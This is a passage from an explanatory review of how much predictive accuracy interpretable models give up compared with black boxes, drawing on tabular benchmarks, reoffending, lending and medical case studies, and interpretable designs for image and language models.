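The EBM is level or ahead on three data sets and behind by 0.001 to 0.009 on the other six. On average it is behind by about 0.003, or three pairs in every 1,000. This slightly overstates the gap, because picking the best of three programs after seeing the test results favours boosted trees. But averaging the probabilities from many EBMs gives a model that is harder to read than a single EBM, which might do a little worse.

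The loss of 0.009 is more serious on the airline data than on the credit data. The credit results vary by about 0.02 from one random split to the next, so the difference could be due to chance. The airline results barely vary. There the EBM puts 14 of every 1,000 pairs in the wrong order and boosted trees only five, which is almost two-thirds fewer errors.

Losses are larger in regression. The usual measure is the root mean squared error, a typical size of the model's mistakes that gives extra weight to large ones. The EBM's error is 4% higher than that of the best boosted trees for concrete strength, 18% higher for diamond prices and 45% higher for the noise an aerofoil makes in a wind tunnel. The noise argument predicts exceptions like the aerofoil result, because such physical measurements contain little randomness. The effects of speed, angle and frequency also combine in ways that a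 sum of curves and a few pairwise interactions can't fully represent.

### How weak opponents and selected data change the answer

The same table can support different conclusions, depending on which interpretable model is compared with the boosted trees. On customer churn, boosted trees score 0.106 higher than the linear model but 0.002 lower than the EBM, which is also interpretable. The linear model's deficit therefore comes from its restriction to straight-line relationships, not from its interpretability.

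Breiman's 2001 comparison had a similar weakness, since its only interpretable models were CART trees. Papers that introduce a new method still often use logistic regression and a standard decision tree as their only interpretable baselines.

Comparing against a weak black box hides the cost of explainability in the same way. On the bank marketing dataset, the EBM's AUC is 0.037 higher than that of a random forest at its default settings (0.726), but 0.003 lower than that of a tuned LightGBM. A fair test therefore compares the best available interpretable and black-box models, tuned with comparable effort.

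The choice of data matters just as much. An advocate of interpretable models could show no loss in predictive performance by reporting only blood donation, churn and insurance, while an opponent could show a loss by reporting only aerofoils and diamonds. Older collections also contain many problems that few people would solve with a tabular model today. Erickson and colleagues applied their criteria to earlier benchmarks, and only 13 of the 196 data sets in one well-known study and nine of the 72 in another met them. This is a reason to be cautious about older results. For example, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on data sets from the University of California, Irvine's repository.

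TabArena has its own bias, since it excludes data that change over time and uses each table as given. Rudin's objection to fixed data sets also applies, because a benchmark doesn't measure the gains from corrections that a readable model makes possible.

### Pretrained models have widened the gap

Until recently, a model for tabular data learned from one table at a time. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that has been trained on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. A program makes each artificial table by drawing a random network of causes and effects, generating columns of numbers from it and picking one column as the outcome. After training on enough of these tables, the model can make predictions for an unfamiliar table in a single pass, without changing its weights. The user gives it the labelled cases and the new cases together.

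In 2025, TabPFNv2, the best-known of these models, could handle at most 10,000 training cases and 500 columns. It did very well within those limits, but boosted trees and ordinary neural networks led the overall table. By the end of October 2026, the pretrained models had moved far ahead. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) give results for 99 entries, including these models, in *TabAbax*, a report on their own pretrained model.

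| Model | Type | Elo rating | Gap to best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained | 1,957 | 4.4 |
| LimiX-2 | Pretrained | 1,948 | 3.3 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 1,859 | 7.6 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7 |
| EBM | Interpretable | 1,254 | 20.6 |
| Random forest | Many trees | 1,173 | 22.7 |
| Linear model | Interpretable | 988 | 33.8 |

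Progress has been fast. The TabPFN model that *TabPFN-3* (2026) introduced in May now scores 1,626, more than 200 points below its successor. An updated LimiX-2 reached about 1,998 in November, based on the scores in *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means that a model should win on about ten data sets for each one it loses. LightGBM should therefore beat the EBM on about 71% of data sets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. But *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that Elo ratings don't reflect the size of a win. A model that is 0.001 behind on every data set would have a very low rating, although few users would notice the difference.

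The last column does take the size of the differences into account. It shows the percentage by which the lowest error on each data set is below the model's own error, averaged over all 51 data sets. For yes/no problems, the error is 1 minus the AUC. Using percentages can make small differences look large when both models are nearly perfect. By the same calculation, boosted trees improve on the EBM by 64% on the airline data and by 4% on the credit data, although the AUC gap is 0.009 in both cases.

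By this measure, the EBM is much closer to boosted trees (20.6% against 17.1%) than either is to the pretrained models. Its weakness is concentrated in the 13 regression problems, where a tuned EBM ranks below XGBoost at its default settings.

The industry analyst AIMultiple ran a smaller test. On tables of 1,001 to 10,000 rows that mix numbers and categories, LimiX-2 had an average AUC of 0.855, compared with 0.834 for CatBoost, the best older model. On larger mixed tables, the best pretrained models averaged 0.892 and LightGBM averaged 0.876. If EBMs trail boosted trees by a few thousandths, as in the nine problems above, requiring an interpretable model now lowers AUC by around 0.02 on yes/no problems. This estimate is rough because it combines tests on different data, but it is several times the loss of a year or two ago.

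The lead may be smaller where future cases differ from past ones. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, includes problems where the model must predict for later dates or unseen groups. On its 98 classification data sets, Kumo-Tabular's rating implies it beats a tuned CatBoost about 80% of the time, compared with 96% across all of TabArena. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because TabArena's includes regression, where pretrained models are strongest. Nobody has entered an EBM in the BeyondArena ranking, so the performance lost to interpretability there is unknown.

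Pretrained models are also harder to interpret than boosted trees, since each prediction depends on millions of weights and on all the labelled cases. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that different models of this type make their final predictions fairly simply, by comparing a new case with similar labelled ones. This might eventually help people explain the models, but they aren't interpretable yet.

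### New interpretable designs

Several groups are trying to close the gap by making neural networks more explainable. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) starts with an ordinary neural network. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the first one's internal signals into a list of features, only some of which are active for any one case. The final prediction is a weighted sum of these features. A separate program gives each feature a meaning by looking for a short rule that describes the training cases that activate it most. In a model of income, for example, one feature has the rule "aged 20 or under and working 24 hours a week or less".

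Elhadri and colleagues tested the model on seven data sets and scored it by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight. It beat logistic regression and single decision trees on six of the seven. It trailed XGBoost on six, by between 0.004 and 0.064, and beat it by 0.002 on the other. It matched or beat the plain neural network it was built on in six. They didn't compare it with an EBM, so we don't know whether it improves on the best existing interpretable models.

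Its interpretability is also open to question. A single prediction used 29 features on average in the income model and 115 in a model of forest types, each described by its own rule. The weighted sum of these features is exact, but the rules are post-hoc explanations that only approximate what the features represent, and some fit poorly. The rule about young part-time workers, for example, covers only 43% of the cases it should describe.

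Another design deals with the joint effects of two inputs, which a plain GAM misses and an EBM can show only by becoming harder to read. In a model of bicycle rentals, for instance, a reader has to combine one curve with seven two-dimensional surfaces to see the effect of the hour. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes drawing several curves for the same input instead, and a simple condition determines which one applies. The hour then has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with a broad peak around midday.

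On the bicycle data, this removed 83% of the difference in error between a plain GAM and one with pairs. Across 24 data sets, the new models never did worse than a plain GAM, and on more than half they matched or beat an EBM with pairs. In a trial, 25 people answered questions more accurately from the curves than from the surfaces. The gain is mostly in readability, and the pretrained models still lead. The program that builds the new models first trains a black box, by default boosted trees, to find which inputs interact, and then fits the readable curves to the data. A pretrained model could replace the boosted trees.

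### Equally accurate models can tell different stories

Even when interpretable models lose little or no accuracy, users still have to choose among several that predict about equally well. Chang, Tan and colleagues trained GAMs with several different algorithms on ten classification data sets in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021). The most accurate GAMs had similar scores but quite different curves.

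In the Broward County records of rearrest, Chang and colleagues found that one GAM showed almost no effect of race on predicted risk, while another with similar accuracy showed a strong one. The results differ because the algorithms treat inputs with overlapping information differently. A standard EBM takes the inputs in turn, so each gets a share of the effect. The researchers also built a "greedy" version, which always works on whichever input reduces the error most. It puts nearly all the weight on a few strong inputs, so race seems not to matter even if those inputs partly stand in for it. Anyone who checked only the greedy model's graph for race could wrongly conclude that the data contain no racial pattern.

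The choice also affected how well the model predicted for small groups. Chang and colleagues measured log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. On census data about income, the greedy model's loss was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other". On the rearrest data, the difference was 0.5% overall and 6.5% for Asian defendants. The second figure is uncertain because there were only 31 Asian defendants, but an average over 6,172 people could easily hide such a difference.

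A GAM's curves show exactly how it predicts, but they can misrepresent the pattern in the data even when the predictions are accurate. Chang and colleagues found an example in intensive-care records. The EBM's curve for a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen showed a sudden drop in the risk of death at 332. Doctors often don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and the missing values had been filled in with the average, 332. A GAM made of smooth curves was among the three most accurate on these records, but its curve couldn't bend sharply enough to show the drop. The curve was distorted between 300 and 600, where it underestimated the risk for patients whose oxygen uptake doctors had measured.

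## What has happened in courts, lending and medicine?

In 2019 Rudin wrote that she had worked on many high-stakes applications in criminal justice, health care, energy and finance, and had not yet found one that needed a fully black-box model. The evidence from models that predict reoffending supports her view, and the evidence from loan models partly supports it. In medicine, interpretable models do well on patient records, but an interpretable version of a strong breast-imaging network is clearly less accurate than the original.

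### COMPAS and the three-rule list

US judges often see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant. One such score, COMPAS, is a commercial product with a secret formula that uses more than 130 facts about each person. Experts designed it from surveys, without a standard machine-learning algorithm. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, which let outsiders compare the score with other models.

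Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran their algorithm CORELS on these records. It produced the three-rule list shown earlier, which predicts rearrest within two years from age, sex and earlier offences alone. On held-out cases the list was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither figure is impressive, because about 45% of defendants in a similar Broward sample reoffended within two years, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 55% of the time.

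This result is weak evidence that a simple model can match a complex one, though people often cite it as proof. COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, and a hand-made score may be easy to match. The comparison does show that defendants and judges got no extra accuracy from the secret model, and that most of its 130 inputs were unnecessary for this task. Angelino and colleagues also compared the rule lists with random forests, which is a better test of whether simple models can match complex ones, and found them equally accurate.

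CORELS also produces a certificate, a proof that no other list built from the same candidate conditions has a better combination of training error and length. The certificate doesn't cover other kinds of model, so a comparison with forests or boosted trees is still needed.

The length of COMPAS makes it less accurate in practice, which doesn't show up in tests on clean data. Staff have to enter the answers, and Rudin points out that typing errors are common. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out, whereas anyone can see what the three-rule list leaves out.

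### Twelve kinds of reoffending in two places

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, ran a much broader test, using 1,956 records from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. They predicted six kinds of new offence (any crime, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanor) over six months and two years, for a total of twelve tasks in each place. These are the AUCs for any new offence within two years.

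| Model | Type | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | Many trees | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| EBM | Additive | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Additive stumps | Additive, at most 15 inputs | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| CART | Single tree | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| RiskSLIM | Points score | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Arnold PSA | Points score used by courts | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | Secret score used by courts | 0.631 | not tested |

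In Broward, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) did slightly better than both black boxes, but there were too few records for the differences to mean much. In Kentucky, XGBoost beat the best interpretable model on all twelve tasks, by 0.004 to 0.015 in AUC. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is "no practical loss in accuracy" and describe gaps of around 0.01 as smaller than the uncertainty. The claim about uncertainty is doubtful, because on most Kentucky tasks the AUC varied by only a few thousandths between test folds, so a lead on all twelve is probably real. The size of that lead may be somewhat overstated, since EBMs trained so slowly on the Kentucky data that the researchers tried only one setting for them.

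The scores that courts already use help in judging whether a loss of about 0.01 matters in practice. The Arnold PSA, a published points score that uses seven items to predict new crimes, trails the EBM by 0.040 in Kentucky. A court that replaced it with an EBM would therefore get most of the improvement that XGBoost offers.

Very simple models lose more predictive performance. The Kentucky RiskSLIM score uses only the number of earlier arrests, giving one point for at least two, another for at least three and another for at least five. Totals from 0 to 3 correspond to risks of about 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. A judge could memorise this score, but its AUC is 0.051 below that of XGBoost. The EBM, which people can also read, has an AUC 0.043 higher than the RiskSLIM score, so most of the loss comes from requiring such a small model.

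### Moving a model to another place

Courts commonly adopt scores developed elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this by training models in Kentucky and testing them in Broward, and vice versa, using only the inputs that both data sets contained. In Broward, an EBM trained in Kentucky had an AUC of 0.612, compared with 0.663 for one trained locally. For XGBoost, the figures were 0.617 and 0.659. The losses were larger for models trained in Broward and tested in Kentucky, at 0.046 to 0.120 for the interpretable models and 0.051 to 0.086 for the rest. Some of that may be due to Broward's small number of records rather than the change of location.

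Interpretable models therefore transferred between regions no better than black boxes, but they helped to explain what went wrong. In Broward the chance of a new offence was highest for people aged 18 to 29, while in Kentucky it peaked in the early to middle thirties. Almost all the Broward points scores included age, and none of the Kentucky ones did. Such a difference between the cases a model is trained on and the cases it is used on is called distribution shift. Here it reduced predictive performance about five times as much as choosing an EBM over XGBoost did in Kentucky, so a county that wants better predictions should first retrain its model on local records.

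The Broward records have since become a standard test case for simple models. Rudin and colleagues showed in 2024 that an algorithm can now list the 1,365 best small decision trees for these records. The three-rule list is one of many short models with similar accuracy, and a court could choose among them by other criteria, such as how they treat different groups.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition in explainable machine learning. It released about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against their houses. Each application had 23 inputs from credit records. Entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain their models. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers believed that no interpretable model would be accurate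 on these data.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry that won a special award from FICO. The model builds a credit score from smaller scores for separate topics, as banks have long done. It works in four steps.

1. An algorithm cuts each input into ranges, at the thresholds that best separate defaulters from others.
2. The designers sort the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history.
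3. Each group has its own small additive model, which gives a probability of default based on that group alone.
4. A weighted sum of the ten probabilities, passed through an S-shaped function, gives the final probability.

Written out, the last step is

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀),

where r₁ to r₁₀ are the ten groups' probabilities, the α's are their weights, b is a baseline and σ is the S-shaped function. None of the weights can be negative. Where lenders expect an input to push risk in only one direction, the points for its ranges can't be negative either. Together these limits ensure that, for example, a better outside credit rating never raises the predicted risk. The model gives an applicant with an outside rating of 33 a total of 1.799 points for that input, made up of 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768 for falling below four thresholds, minus 1.094 for having a rating at all.

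Chen and colleagues compared the model with other methods by holding out a different tenth of the applications each time. They gave the other methods the inputs in two forms, the original numbers and the ranges from step 1.

| Model | AUC, original inputs | AUC, inputs cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | not applicable | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
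| Neural network, two layers | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Single tree (CART) | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

The additive model has the highest AUC, but its lead of 0.006 over XGBoost is much smaller than the variation of 0.02 to 0.03 between test folds. We can safely conclude only that it did about as well as the best black boxes. Cutting the inputs into ranges mattered more than the choice of model, and raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.030 and of XGBoost by 0.018. This fits Rudin's claim that differences between algorithms shrink once analysts have prepared the data well. But boosted trees normally find their own thresholds, so XGBoost's large gain from ready-made ones may also mean that it was overfitting and needed better tuning.

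Other entrants used far simpler models. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that IBM's researchers submitted two rules with three conditions each. The rules were right for 72% of applicants, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The submission won first place in an evaluation in which data scientists saw only the explanations and had to predict the model's output. When Chen and colleagues ran the same algorithm, they measured a similar accuracy, 71.1%, but an AUC of only 0.621. A lender that needs only a yes or no would lose little by using such rules, but one that sets interest rates by ranking applicants would lose a great deal. An additive model with 11 inputs ranks applicants much better, with an AUC of 0.79, and Rudin and colleagues report that it takes about three seconds to fit.

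The FICO data may also suit simple models unusually well. About half of the applicants defaulted, which suggests that someone had already selected them as high-risk. They are probably hard to predict because their outcomes are noisy, and noise shrinks the advantage of complex models. Success on this data is therefore a poor guide to success on loan data with clearer patterns, although Rudin and colleagues argue that interpretable models that succeed on such a hard group should succeed elsewhere.

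### Larger collections of loans

On other loan data, black boxes usually predict better than logistic regression, the method lenders have traditionally used. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a well-known 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which combining many models raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. More recent comparisons have had similar results. For *PaMIR* (2026), Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues assembled 19 public data sets with 1.24 million loans, firms and card accounts. With up to 20,000 rows from each set, boosted trees had an average AUC of 0.785 and logistic regression had 0.725, both without tuning.

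That average gap of 0.060 depends heavily on three of the 19 data sets. All three concern bankruptcies among the same sample of Polish companies, at different forecasting horizons, and boosted trees lead by 0.16 to 0.28 on each. Without them, the average gap falls to 0.028. Logistic regression is ahead on five of the 19, including the widely used German credit data.

The gap also depends on how many outcomes the lender knows. A new lender has to wait months or years to learn who defaults, so Liashkov and colleagues also scored each application using only the outcomes the lender would have known at the time.

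| Known outcomes | Logistic regression (AUC) | Boosted trees (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 0.606 | 0.600 |
| 100–299 | 0.684 | 0.667 |
| 300–999 | 0.702 | 0.717 |
| 1,000–2,999 | 0.722 | 0.761 |
| 3,000–9,999 | 0.721 | 0.774 |
| 10,000 or more | 0.704 | 0.743 |

The rows cover somewhat different data sets, so figures are easier to compare within a row than within a column. The figures match the theory that a flexible model needs many cases before its flexibility improves its predictions. A small lender with 200 completed loans would lose no predictive performance by using logistic regression.

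Pretrained models may be changing this. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 loan-default data sets with between 1,000 and about 530,000 loans. The pretrained network TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, and CatBoost was the best of the older methods with 0.750. With only 750 loans, TabPFN-3 had 0.700, compared with 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. These results weaken what used to be a good reason for lenders with little data to prefer a simple model.

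Baesens and colleagues also removed defaulters from six large data sets to imitate portfolios in which default is rare. When 15% of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3 led logistic regression by 0.067. At 0.25%, its lead shrank to 0.029, and logistic regression had overtaken CatBoost. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 original data sets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 points on average. AUC doesn't measure this error. A bank can ignore it when ranking applicants, but must correct it before using the predictions to set aside money for expected losses.

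The largest study, *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (Sirignano, Sadhwani and Giesecke, 2016), used monthly records for more than 120 million US mortgages from 1995 to 2014, with 272 inputs, to predict whether each loan would stay on schedule, fall behind, end in foreclosure or be paid off early. A network with five hidden layers predicted better than a linear model, mostly because it was better at predicting early repayment, which costs investors interest. The researchers then used each model to choose the 20,000 loans most likely to stay on schedule from a pool of 100,000. After a year, the loans chosen with the network had lost 46% less than those chosen with the linear model, assuming that early repayment costs 5% of a loan and foreclosure 40%.

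The network did better because the effect of one input depends on the values of others. For instance, rising house prices reduce late payments much more when unemployment is high than when it is low, and once a house has doubled in value, the local job market hardly matters. A linear model can't represent this unless an analyst adds the combination by hand. An EBM could represent many such pairs, but Sirignano and colleagues didn't test an EBM, and they also found strong effects that involve three inputs at once.

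Most of these studies overstate what a lender would lose by using an interpretable model, because they test logistic regression rather than the best interpretable model. In the comparison by Liashkov and colleagues, boosted trees beat logistic regression by 0.051 on data about Taiwanese credit cards. On the same data in the TabArena benchmark, an EBM came within 0.001 of boosted trees.

Attempts to improve interpretable models for lending have had mixed results. In *Look Who's Talking* (2021), which predicts defaults among small Italian firms, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.843, an additive model designed for rare events had 0.819, and logistic regression had 0.809. The additive model therefore closed less than a third of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (De Lange, Bogaert and colleagues, 2025) reports more success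 with models that add together smooth curves, straight lines and short rules taken from tree ensembles. These models beat other interpretable ones and were competitive with the best black boxes, especially when most inputs were numbers.

### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

The best-known medical case began in the 1990s, when several US institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals hoped to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate program that learned readable rules from the same records produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

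Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than average. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. A hospital that used a model that had learned this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept asthma patients alive. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned. The researchers decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

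In 2015 Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who had trained the network, and several colleagues fitted a generalized additive model with some joint effects, an early form of the EBM, to the records of 14,199 patients, using 46 inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Interpretability did not visibly reduce predictive performance here. Doctors could also see the asthma effect on its own graph, along with similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and could delete or redraw any of them without retraining the model.

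The asthma rule made the model more accurate on the test set because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Removing the rule would slightly lower the measured AUC but make the model safer to use. Deleting the asthma column before training would not reliably fix the problem, because other inputs linked to asthma could carry the same pattern.

Caruana's team also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using data on nearly 300,000 patients and almost 4,000 inputs. The additive model and boosted trees both had an AUC of about 0.783. But no doctor can study 4,000 graphs, one for each input, so checking the reasons for one patient's prediction is easier than checking the whole model.

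Black boxes can hide similar faults. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that responded to the word "portable", which appears on images from mobile machines. Hospitals tend to use those machines for patients too ill to move, so the word helps prediction even though it gives no information about the lungs. Rudin argues that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem. The network's developers did find it, though, which shows that such faults can be detected in a black box, even if they are easy to miss.

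### Clinical predictions and intensive-care scores

Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed the wider medical evidence in 2019. They found 71 studies with 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine-learning methods such as random forests and neural networks. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the other 137, machine learning performed better on average, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.85. Much of the reported advantage therefore seems to come from flaws in the comparisons, such as testing a model on cases that had influenced its design.

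The median study in the review had only 1,250 patients. Flexible models need more data, so the result is weak evidence about hospitals with hundreds of thousands of electronic records. The review also predates the pretrained models that now do well on small tabular datasets.

Intensive-care units have relied on points scores for decades, and researchers now have better algorithms for building them. In 2017, Aaron Struck and colleagues used one of these algorithms, RiskSLIM, to develop 2HELPS2B, which estimates a patient's risk of having a seizure from an initial recording of brain activity. They built it from the recordings of nearly 4,800 patients. Five of its six items are worth one point each, and the sixth, brief bursts of rhythmic activity, is worth two. A total of 0 means a risk of about 5%, 1 means 12%, 2 means 27% and 3 means 50%. Doctors can use the score to decide who needs long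 monitoring. Its AUC is about 0.82, which is high for a score that doctors can calculate in their heads.

To predict deaths in intensive care, a group that includes Rudin built GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm that produces many points scores of similar quality so that doctors can choose one. On two large public collections of patient records, its scores predicted better than OASIS and SAPS II, two established scores also derived from data. They performed about as well as APACHE IV, a more elaborate score, with at most a third as many parameters. These results show that hospitals can gain accuracy without giving up a score they can read, though not that a points score can match the best black box.

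### Breast images

Breast imaging allows a rare direct comparison between a strong neural network and an interpretable version of it. Mirai, a network from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a woman's mammograms to predict her risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. Jon Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues suspected that it relied largely on differences between the left and right breast. In 2024 they published AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's first layers, which turn images into features, and replaces the rest with a simple comparison of matching areas in the two breasts. The area with the largest difference determines the score, and a radiologist can see where it is.

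On about 210,000 mammograms from nearly 82,000 patients, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, and Mirai had 0.84. For cancer within five years, AsymMirai had 0.66 and Mirai had 0.71. AsymMirai keeps much of the performance with just one comparison, which suggests that Mirai's reasoning is simpler than its size implies. But the loss of 0.05 is several times the loss in the Kentucky courts, and AsymMirai is only partly interpretable. A radiologist can see which areas differ, but the features used to measure the difference still come from a neural network that nobody can interpret.

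### Does any of these tasks need a black box?

Rudin's statement describes her own experience, so a counterexample from someone else's work would count against it only if it were treated as a general rule. AsymMirai is the most serious candidate for such a counterexample. If a hospital used the scores to choose women for extra scans, AsymMirai, the less accurate model, would probably miss some cancers that Mirai would catch. Whether Mirai is necessary depends on how often radiologists could use the area AsymMirai highlights to correct a wrong score. The two models' AUCs don't measure this, because they describe each model working alone.

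The loan results are harder to classify. The FICO data support Rudin, and the study of Italian firms counts against her, at least for the additive model it tested. The mortgage study shows that a linear model is inadequate, but this doesn't contradict Rudin, who has never claimed that every interpretable model is accurate enough. Contradicting her would require training a modern additive model or a set of optimized trees on the same 120 million mortgages and showing that it still falls well short.

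The reoffending and pneumonia studies support her most clearly, because both compared good interpretable models with good black boxes on the same people. Both tasks use tables of meaningful inputs, and their outcomes depend on many factors the tables leave out. Theory predicts that interpretable models lose little predictive performance under these conditions.

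## What does explainability cost in image and language models?

Interpretable models do well on tables partly because each column already means something. An image is a grid of numbers, and Mumuni and Mumuni point out that a single pixel by itself gives no useful clue about a model's decision. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, contains 150,528 numbers. A GAM would need a curve for each of them, and a reader would learn nothing from the curves, because the same pixel can show part of a bird in one photo and sky in another. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but their effect depends on the words around them. Neural networks became accurate on images and text by building their own features from these raw inputs, and ordinary training does nothing to make those features readable.

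The labels also contain little noise, which weakens the earlier argument for simple models. Rudin notes that if a photo shows a chair, it always shows a chair. Text is a less clear case than she suggests, because most sentences can continue in several ways, although some text, such as a sum, has only one right continuation.

Rudin nevertheless argued in 2019 that some forms of interpretability can be built into image models without losing accuracy, although interpretability is harder to define for images. Researchers have since tried several designs for images and text.

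### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) introduced a prototype network called ProtoPNet and tested it on photos of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet works in four steps.

1. An ordinary image network divides the photo into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of between 128 and 512 numbers.
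2. The model holds ten prototypes for each species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of a real training photo, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
3. For each prototype, the model finds the closest patch in the new photo and turns the distance d between them into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant.
4. A weighted sum of the scores gives a total for each species, and the highest total determines the prediction.

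One photo of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. A bird expert can look at the matching patches and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

Early in training, a prototype can be any list of numbers. The algorithm then moves it to the nearest patch of a training photo of the same species, so that people can see it. This move can change predictions, although Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the damage when the prototypes don't move far.

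On photos of cars, ProtoPNet was at most 3% less accurate than the ordinary network it was built on. Combining three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 91.4%, close to some of the best models of the time, but a reader then has three sets of comparisons to check. An earlier design, in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), was 99.2% accurate on handwritten digits, an easy test, both with and without prototypes. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) found that other prototype networks lost accuracy when their prototypes were moved to patches of real images. Its own version, which puts fewer restrictions on the form of a prototype, nearly matched or beat the underlying networks on each of four data sets.

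These losses are small, but the models are only partly interpretable. An ordinary neural network still produces the numbers that describe each patch, as in the interpretable breast-imaging model. A person can see that the model treats two patches as similar, but can't tell whether it does so because of their colour, shape or background.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model has to predict named concepts before it predicts the answer:

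image → concepts → answer.

A model that identifies birds might first estimate concepts such as whether the bird has a hooked beak or a red breast, and then name the species from those estimates alone. If the second step is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each concept contributed. Training requires each image to be labelled with both its concepts and its species, and penalises errors in either.

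*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that the restriction often reduces accuracy because the final step can't use anything in the image that the concepts leave out. Errors in the concepts also add up. On the same 200 bird species, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a standard bottleneck that predicted about 95% of the concepts correctly but only about 71% of the species. If a species depended on 20 concepts and their errors were independent, a model with 95% accuracy on each would get all 20 right for only 36% of photos. Species accuracy can be higher than that because the final step can tolerate some mistakes.

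Some designers add a side channel, a few extra unlabelled signals that bypass the concepts. This recovers accuracy, but part of the prediction then depends on signals a person can't read. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes leaving out the side channel and training the model to imitate a black box, called the teacher. Imitating the teacher gives the model more information to learn from than the correct answers alone.

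*AnyBottle* (2026) suggests that the loss can nearly disappear. It also learns from a black-box teacher, but selects a small set of concepts for each task without needing people to label them. It matched its teacher's accuracy on most of six image data sets, did better on a data set of 102 kinds of flower, and came within two percentage points on data sets of dogs and skin lesions. The skin-lesion result is less impressive because the teacher was weak. The tests also only involved sorting images into fixed categories, which is much narrower than what general-purpose image models now do. As with prototypes, a person can follow how the model gets from concepts to an answer, but not how its network detects the concepts.

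### Weight-sparse transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that combine layers that copy information between positions in a text with layers that process it at each position. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron connects to many others, and a single concept may be spread over many neurons.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code with most weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

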